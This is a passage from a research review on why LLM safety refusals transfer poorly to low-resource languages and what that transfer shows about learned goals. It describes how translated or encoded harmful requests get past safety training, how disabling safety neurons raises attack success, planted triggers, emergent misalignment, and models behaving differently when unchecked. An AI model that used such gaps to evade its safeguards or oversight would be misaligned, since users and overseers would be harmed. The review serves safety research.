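In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto made the most direct attempt to separate recognizing harm from deciding to refuse. They extended the translated requests to 23 languages and tested the same three models as Wang and colleagues. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. The models refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

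The researchers then calculated a direction from the ten high-resource languages and gave each request a harmfulness score, *s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*, where *v* is that direction scaled to length 1. They measured how often a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one, which would be 0.5 by chance. Most languages were above 0.85, and even the worst low-resource results were far above chance. In several cases the scores separated harmful from harmless requests well, even though the model seldom refused the harmful ones.

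The scores were lower overall in low-resource languages, which may explain how a model can separate harmful requests from harmless ones yet fail to refuse the harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse any request scoring above 6. If harmful requests in English score about 10 and harmless ones about 2, it makes the right decision each time. If the scores in Yoruba are about 5 and −1, they still separate the two perfectly, but the model answers everything because no request scores above 6.

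If this is the problem, moving the threshold should help, and it did. One or two labeled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the target language often made a classifier based on these scores noticeably more accurate. When the researchers used a classifier built with 32 examples of each kind to decide whether to strengthen or remove the direction, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in the six low-resource languages grew from about 34 points to 54.5. The model still answered some harmful requests after the researchers strengthened the direction, so a low score can't be the only cause.

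Two other studies also find that models can recognize a harmful request without refusing it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model in English and several Indian languages. In the model's middle layers, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests was nearly the same in English as in the Indian languages, with an average similarity of 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical. The separation along that direction was smaller in the Indian languages (22 to 25 units) than in English (37.4). The change in activity that produces a refusal came in later layers and in a different direction, so a model built this way could recognize harmful requests equally well in two languages but refuse them in only one.

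*Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, found that harmfulness was detectable in three models for all but the lowest-resource languages. In most failures to refuse, the model represented the harm but its refusal signal was too weak. In a few, all in the lowest-resource group, the model did not recognize the harm.

### How easy the harmless requests are

These results depend on which harmless requests researchers use for comparison. Aziz and colleagues took theirs from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A model could separate those from requests for malware or bombs by subject alone, without representing harm. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) replaced them with harmless requests that are harder to tell from harmful ones. Qwen2.5 7B and the multilingual Aya Expanse 8B then separated the two less well the fewer resources a language had. In *Linear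 Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), classifiers that read a model's activity flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

The claim that failures in low-resource languages are not failures of representation is therefore too strong, because a model may represent well that a request in Yoruba is about explosives but represent poorly that the person wants to hurt someone. Aziz and colleagues also make a narrower claim, for which they have good evidence, that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures.

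Results for four African languages are harder to reconcile with theirs. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each language they calculated the difference *r*_ℓ between harmful and harmless requests, and measured how much of the English difference *r*_en it contains:

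retained share = (*r*_en · *r*_ℓ) / (*r*_en · *r*_en).

English scores 100% by definition. Nearly all the other results were below 10%, and several were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Each language's score is the similarity between its direction and the English one, multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. Swahili scored below English in Llama both because its direction differed and because its signal was weaker. The similarity was 0.46, so the Swahili difference must have been about 59% as long as the English one (0.46 × 0.59 ≈ 0.27).

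In Qwen2.5, the retained share for literal translations into Swahili was −1.1%, so harmful requests scored slightly lower than harmless ones along the English direction. But Aziz and colleagues found that the two were clearly separated in Swahili in a Qwen2.5 model of about the same size, at a neighboring layer. They derived their direction from ten pooled languages and used different requests, and either difference might explain the conflict. Tokenization could also distort the results for African languages, particularly Amharic, which the models break into many small pieces.

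Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understood the requests but did not connect them to refusal. Their best example is a fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request. The answer shows that the model understood the Swahili, but it doesn't show whether the model recognized the harm. They also estimated that the models had only about a 1% chance of starting a standard refusal. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the 43.9% refusal rate from the 23-language study, because the estimate leaves out refusals in unexpected words or languages. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

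### Safety pathways

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues looked at individual neurons and the connections between them, whereas a direction summarizes a whole layer at once. For each language, they found neurons that contribute to refusing harmful requests but not to ordinary answers. They linked two such neurons in neighboring layers if both tended to be active on the same harmful requests, or if changing the first also changed the second. They call these connections safety pathways. The shared pathways are those a language has in common with English.

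The researchers then disabled these pathways and measured the average attack success rate in languages other than English. AdvBench-x, like MultiJail, is a set of translated harmful requests.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Random pathways disabled | Shared pathways disabled | All of the language's safety pathways disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 31.4% | 31.2% | 52.7% | 60.3% |
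| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 43.9% | 41.1% | 53.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 32.5% | 32.3% | 91.7% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 43.9% | 44.1% | 79.0% | 77.4% |

Disabling the pathways shared with English did much more damage than disabling an equal number of random ones, which made little difference. Refusals in other languages therefore depend partly on neurons that also produce refusals in English. Languages that shared more pathways with English were also safer before any were disabled.

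In Qwen3, disabling only the shared pathways weakened refusal more than disabling all of the pathways, even though these include the shared ones. Perhaps some of the other pathways suppress refusal. The rates for the unmodified Qwen3 also differ between parts of the paper, so the exact effect sizes deserve some caution.

Training only the parameters on the English pathways, with safety examples in several languages, also helped in languages without examples. Miao and colleagues left out one language at a time when training Gemma 2 9B. On MultiJail, the average attack success rate in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The drop was larger in Korean (10.2% to 1.9%) than in Bengali (13.0% to 7.3%). Like the training in 44 languages, this is an easier test of transfer than training in English alone.

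These experiments support the idea of a shared mechanism but don't show which step fails in Bengali. The researchers chose neurons for their contribution to refusals, and a neuron can contribute by detecting harm or by helping to write "I cannot".

### What a larger model changes

If larger models do carry refusals over to other languages more fully, it could be because more languages share the refusal direction or because the models recognize harm in more languages. The evidence so far favors the second explanation, but no study covered here measures both harm recognition and the decision to refuse at several model sizes.

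For languages with a fair amount of text, even small models seem to use the same direction across languages. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the English and Arabic vectors each worked in the other language. Larger models therefore have little room to improve on this, at least in such languages.

Models have more room to improve at recognizing harm. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* asked models to summarize in English the goal of each harmful request and label its intent. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal 99.2% of the time when the request was in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of the time in four lower-resource languages. The study's other groups, which include some models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, identified it 60.1% to 94.7% of the time in those languages. The gap is large, although the groups differ in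 more than size.

Better understanding does not by itself make a model safer. When the smaller models understood a request in a lower-resource language, they gave harmful answers about as often as for the same request in English (71.0% against 67.9%). When they did not understand it, they gave harmful answers less often than in English (53.7% against 63.8%). This fits the idea that failures could rise with model size before they fall.

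The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 complied with 74.0% of harmful requests in Yoruba, and the 14-billion-parameter version with 61.5%. With 572 requests per language, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate studies, by Wang and colleagues and by Ivanova. The larger model may simply have had better safety training, since it also complied less in English (4.9% against 9.6%) and the gap between Yoruba and English shrank only from 64 points to 57.

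Yoruba's separation score was lower in the larger model (0.085) than in the smaller one (0.29), even though the larger model refuses more. This is weak evidence that larger models recognize harm less well, because each study measured separation at a different layer and the scores did not explain the Yoruba results even within a single study.

One result hints that the direction itself improves with model size. Abu Shairah and colleagues exchanged safety vectors between Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On one set of harmful prompts, strengthening the smaller model's own vector cut its attack success rate from 81.2% to 43.9%, while using the larger model's vector cut it to 34.5%. The larger model's vector also worked better than the smaller model's in the larger model itself. They did not test this exchange across languages, and a vector that works better in English might not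 work better in Yoruba.

The Llama models trained on English refusals would be good for testing both steps. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote fluent answers in Slovenian but gave harmful answers to almost a fifth of the harmful requests. If its internal activity separates those requests from closely matched harmless ones, the English training failed to connect recognition to refusal. If not, the model did not recognize the harm, despite its good Slovenian.

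## What transfer can show about a model's goals

The experiments don't provide enough evidence to infer a model's goals from its behavior in two languages. If the 70-billion-parameter Llama recognizes harm in Slovenian but complies anyway, that could mean it learned to avoid harm only in English. Its refusals in Polish suggest the opposite, that it learned to avoid harm in general.

### What a refusal depends on

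Goal attachment refers to the feature of the training situation that a learned behavior or aim depends on. In English refusal training, every refused request is both harmful and in English. A researcher has to separate these two features to find out which one refusal depends on.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to find a yellow line in a maze, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had favored color over shape.

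For refusals, the equivalent test compares harmful and harmless requests within each language:

*D* = (share of harmful requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused).

If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones in English, *D* is 90 points. Rates of 60% and 2% in Slovenian would give 58 points, so refusals would still depend mostly on whether the request is harmful. If the rates were 60% and 55%, *D* would be 5 points, and something other than harm would explain most of the refusals. Refusals depend on harm regardless of language if *D* is large and about equal in every language the model can handle. The harmless requests have to closely resemble the harmful ones, or *D* may only measure a difference in subject.

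The condition about what the model can handle separates a wrong goal from a lack of ability. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call a model capable of a task if it can do the task well after a little tuning. They call its behavior consistent with a goal if it does the task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in a new setting but its behavior there fits some other goal. On this definition, a model that writes nonsense in Zulu does not count as having a wrong goal in Zulu.

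The standard example comes from the video game CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program still dodged every obstacle but usually ran past the coin to the end. *CoinRun* (2023) describes such cases with two rewards, the intended *R* and another, *R*′. The program acts as if it were maximizing *R*′ in both training and testing, but this maximizes *R* only in training.

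### Why one refusal says little about a goal

Shah and colleagues' definition is weak enough that even a simple habit of refusing counts as pursuing a goal. It requires neither a goal represented inside the network nor any desire to reach it.

Langosco and colleagues propose a stricter test. They compare two probabilities for the sequence of actions a program takes: the probability if the program is pursuing some reward, and the probability if it is following a fixed rule. The first is averaged over many possible rewards and the second over many possible rules. The program counts as goal-directed if the first probability is larger on average.

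A run through an unfamiliar game level can pass this test because dozens of different moves lead to the same place. A refusal is usually a single act, and it is about equally likely whether the model has the goal "avoid helping with crimes" or follows the rule "write 'I cannot' after this kind of request." Refusals are therefore convenient for measuring transfer but poor evidence of goals in the stricter sense.

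A reward model's scores are even weaker evidence about the goals of the model it trains. The CoinRun program had one part that chose moves and another, the critic, that predicted future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same levels. Similarly, if a reward model trained in English scores Turkish summaries well, that shows what the reward model responds to, but the model trained on those scores may come to depend on something else that happens to go with high scores.

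### From transfer to a language-independent goal

The argument that transfer reveals a general goal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers trained the behavior only in language A.
2. The behavior also appears in language B.
3. The best explanation is that training linked the behavior to a meaning that both languages share.
4. Therefore, the model's goal does not depend on language.

The first premise is often uncertain because text that developers describe as English usually contains other languages. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) showed this for common pretraining datasets. Even when less than 1% of a large dataset is not in English, that can be hundreds of millions of tokens. The paper also found that "English" models did better in languages that had more text in their training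 data. *Multilingual Language Models* (Blevins, 2024) concludes that all language models are multilingual when trained at scale.

Stray non-English text in pretraining mainly explains how a model can read French. It doesn't mean anyone trained the model to refuse French requests, so the first premise can still be true. Stray non-English text in the fine-tuning data is a more direct problem for that premise. InstructGPT's data contained up to about 4,400 non-English prompts, and even a small share might be enough to affect how a model behaves in other languages. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the program much more likely to go for the coin.

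Undisclosed safety training in other languages is another reason to doubt the first premise. That premise is most likely to hold for planted behaviors, which earlier training would not have taught.

The second premise requires the same behavior in both languages. A model that answers a Slovak request with an English refusal, or refuses every Slovak request, only partly meets this condition.

An alternative to the third premise is internal translation, in which the model converts a Thai request into something like English and then applies an English rule. Wang and colleagues' results support the view that refusal directions from different languages are roughly interchangeable, and not only that the English direction works in other languages, at least for languages in which the model reliably refuses. But this doesn't rule out internal translation, because if the middle layers turned Thai into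 English, a direction calculated there from Thai requests would be an English direction too. The small models that developed shared features without any English are better evidence against internal translation.

Krasnodębska and colleagues used a separate system to translate harmless tasks into English and the answers back into the original language. In languages with less text, this gave the 8-billion-parameter models better results than answering directly, but it made little difference at 70 billion parameters. If the smaller models were already translating internally, they were probably not doing it well. The test measured the quality of the writing, though, so the gain may come from writing the answer in English rather than from understanding the request better.

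Internal translation might not matter much in practice. If it works perfectly, a user writing in Thai gets the same refusals as one writing in English, and the two explanations predict different behavior only where the translation goes wrong.

Even if the third premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a habit can also transfer between languages through shared meaning. BLOOM's planted habit of mentioning a company in response to a cue spread to several languages, but it would be strange to call that habit a goal.

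Shah and colleagues point out that many features stay fixed throughout training, and that a learned goal may depend on any of them. They imagine an AI scheduler trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that learns to book restaurants rather than arrange meetings where people prefer. Testing it in French would not reveal the problem, because translation changes only the language and leaves the other features fixed.

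Suppose a model has a 90% chance of refusing a harmful request in Zulu if it has learned to avoid helping with harm, and a 5% chance if it has learned to refuse only in English. Seeing it refuse then multiplies the odds of the first explanation over the second by 18. But a model that has learned to say whatever human graders would approve of may also have a 90% chance of refusing, in which case the refusal doesn't change the odds between avoiding harm and pleasing graders.

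Transfer to other languages can therefore be strong evidence that a behavior doesn't depend on English wording, but it is almost no evidence about which of several language-independent goals a model has, or whether it has any.

### From failure to a goal tied to English

The opposite argument is that if a model refuses a request in English but complies with it in fluent Zulu, its goal of avoiding harm must apply only in English, because the model is competent in Zulu.

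In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) explain such failures without mentioning goals. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may be able to answer some requests that its safety training never prepared it to refuse. They call this mismatched generalization. In one test, they wrote 32 harmful requests in an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read them, so 91% of its answers were unclear and 3% were harmful. GPT-4 could read them, and 34% of its answers were harmful. They say translating a request can have the same effect, and take the encoding result as a reason for caution about how far safety training extends.

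The usual reply to the argument from failure is that the model may not have recognized the harm. A pharmacist who never fills forged prescriptions in English might fill one in French, a language she speaks well, because she doesn't know what French prescriptions normally look like. Her mistake would not show that she objects to forgery only in English.

Shah and colleagues' definition of capability suggests a way to test this reply. If a little tuning in Zulu restores the refusals, the model had the ability and wasn't using it; otherwise, it probably lacked the ability. The evidence is mixed. Some of the ability is often already there, since a few labeled examples can make harm easier to detect from a model's own activity. But Shen and colleagues found that alignment training in lower-resource languages helped very little, and they attribute the bottleneck to pretraining. If the only problem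 had been a goal tied to English, training in those languages should have fixed it.

Even if a model clearly recognizes that a request in Yoruba is harmful, its compliance would not prove that its goal is tied to English. The model might follow the same rule in every language, refusing only when its harm signal passes a certain threshold, and comply because the signal is weaker in Yoruba.

The best evidence for a goal tied to English would be a model that refuses only in English even though its harm signal is equally strong in Zulu. Oppong and colleagues instead found that, in four African languages, literal translations and culturally adapted versions of a request produced very similar activity within each language, but this activity had little connection to the activity that marks harm in English. That is consistent with separate representations of harm in each language, though it could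 also mean that the models represented the harm poorly.

### Four hypotheses and their predictions

The table gives four hypotheses about what refusals depend on after English-only training. A real model may fit different ones in different languages.

| Refusals depend on | Transfer | Over-refusal | Language switching | Growth with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English wording | Little or none | Mainly in English | None, because the model simply complies | None |
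| A shared concept that is harder to reach from some languages | Strong in languages with plenty of text, weak in others | About as common as in English, or rarer | Little | Yes, as the model reaches the concept from more languages |
| English, through internal translation | Only as good as the translation | Extra refusals where the model mistranslates harmless requests | Common, with refusals in English | Yes, as translation improves |
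| A general habit of refusing | Strong even where the model understands little | High in every language | Possible, if the model learned a stock phrase | No clear trend |

English wording alone can't explain the larger Llama's refusals in Polish, although the hypothesis might still describe languages in which almost nothing carries over.

A general habit of refusing is harder to rule out for that model because nobody measured its over-refusal, meaning how often it refuses harmless requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* provides evidence against such a habit under a different kind of training, which used 44 languages and included helpful answers. Llama 3.1 8B learned to refuse harmful requests far more often, but refused harmless ones hardly any more often. In other models, the first stage of training increased over-refusal, but DPO on the model's own answers then reduced it while harmful answers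 stayed rare. For Apertus, the reduction was complete. If the models had only learned a habit of refusing, refusals of harmful and harmless requests should have fallen together.

The hardest part is distinguishing a shared concept from internal translation. The smaller Llama's frequent switching fits internal translation, but it may instead reflect the version of Llama the researchers used. The larger Llama's Polish refusals fit a shared concept better. A more decisive test would be to pretrain a model on equal amounts of several languages other than English, train it to refuse in German, and test it in French and Arabic. If transfer were strong, it could not depend on English. Models pretrained this way exist, but they are probably too small for testing refusals.

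Both hypotheses predict that transfer improves with size, but neither gets much support from the Llama and Apertus comparisons, where the larger model had the bigger gap between English and other languages. Larger models may also be better at writing harmful answers, which could explain the bigger gap under either hypothesis. But an attack success rate alone can't test a hypothesis that can explain both improvement and decline.

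### The case for abstract goals

Ouyang and colleagues saw InstructGPT's behavior in other languages as some evidence that instruction-following had generalized, and counted this among their lessons for alignment research.

One reason to expect this is that the broader rule is simpler. A model that already represents requests by meaning would need an extra condition to refuse only in English, and nothing in English-only data would train it to add one. CoinRun is different because running to the right helped the program find the coin.

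*Who Bridges Safety?* found that, on one multilingual test, training only the parameters on the shared safety pathways worked better than training all of them. The paper concludes that which parameters training changes matters more than how many. It is unclear why those pathways would matter so much if safety training had taught only stock phrases.

### The case for surface generalization

Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning future systems, said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that instruction following had spread to other languages, but refusals often failed when a user asked the model to play a role. He didn't know why one generalized and the other didn't, and doubted that anyone did. Someone who really wanted to avoid helping with crimes would not start helping because a request was framed differently.

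Transfer between languages has similar weaknesses. It depends heavily on how much text in a language the model was trained on. Planted refusals also carried over better when a fixed phrase triggered them than when the subject of the request did, although an abstract goal should depend on the subject. Hawkins and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning in one language could make a model less safe in that language and safer in English, but the effects of a stable goal should not diverge between languages so easily.

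Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety training doesn't reliably transfer from English. They and the researchers who emphasize successful transfer are both writing about behavior, so neither group has shown whether a model has a goal.

The disagreement is partly about which results to treat as typical. Models seem to learn something broader than English wording but narrower than a concern about harm, and each side emphasizes one of these points. A better test would use situations where avoiding harm requires something other than a refusal. For example, a Zulu speaker might ask for help with a message without realizing that it would put someone in danger. If refusal training in English made the model more likely to warn the user in Zulu, that would be better evidence of a goal, because the training included neither Zulu nor warnings.

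### Model size and wrong goals

There is fairly good evidence that larger models share more of their representations across languages, which suggests that whatever goals they learn should depend less on language. It is uncertain whether this holds for refusals, and nobody has tested it directly for goals. Even if larger models' goals do depend less on language, those goals could be good or bad.

A representation shared between languages would spread a wrong goal as readily as a right one. Training a model in English to comply with harmful requests made it comply in several other languages. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked at three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned separately on harmful data. It ranked attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in a text, by their contribution to misaligned behavior.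 Three of the top five heads were in the same places in every copy. Heads in the same place don't necessarily do the same job, and the paper did not test transfer between languages. Still, the result suggests that harmful training can repeatedly use the same parts of a model. If several languages use those parts, the harm could spread to all of them.

Greater ability can also make the effects of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. If the model of reward is biased, improving the model of the world makes the system better at pursuing the wrong thing. Similarly, a language model with better Zulu would be more effective in Zulu at pursuing any goal it had learned in English, whether or not its developers had intended that goal.

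Larger models seem to have more coherent preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models were more decisive and were less likely to contradict themselves, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The rate of such contradictions fell below 1% in the largest. However, a model could be perfectly consistent in English and still have different preferences in Zulu.

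*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested consistency between languages by asking eight models to vote on Swiss political questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 97.9% of the time, and Mistral only 50.0%. These figures need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5.4 voted yes on a little under half the questions, so four unrelated sets of votes with the same yes rates would agree only about 13% of the time. Grok gave the same answer in all four languages 83.3% of the time, but it voted no so often that chance agreement would be about 61%. A model that refuses everything would also look consistent, because it gives the same response to every question.

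GPT-5.4's consistency suggests that some models' answers to value-laden questions depend very little on language. It doesn't show that size is the cause, since the models also differ in training. It also doesn't show that the answers express goals, or that the same model would refuse harmful requests as consistently in Yoruba.

If sharing between languages does increase with model size, testing in a second language will become less useful for finding wrong goals. A small model may reveal a narrow rule by behaving differently in Zulu. A large model whose goal doesn't depend on language would behave the same way in both languages, whether the goal was good or bad. To tell a good goal from a bad one, researchers would have to vary something else that stayed fixed in training, such as whether the context suggests that anyone will check the answer.
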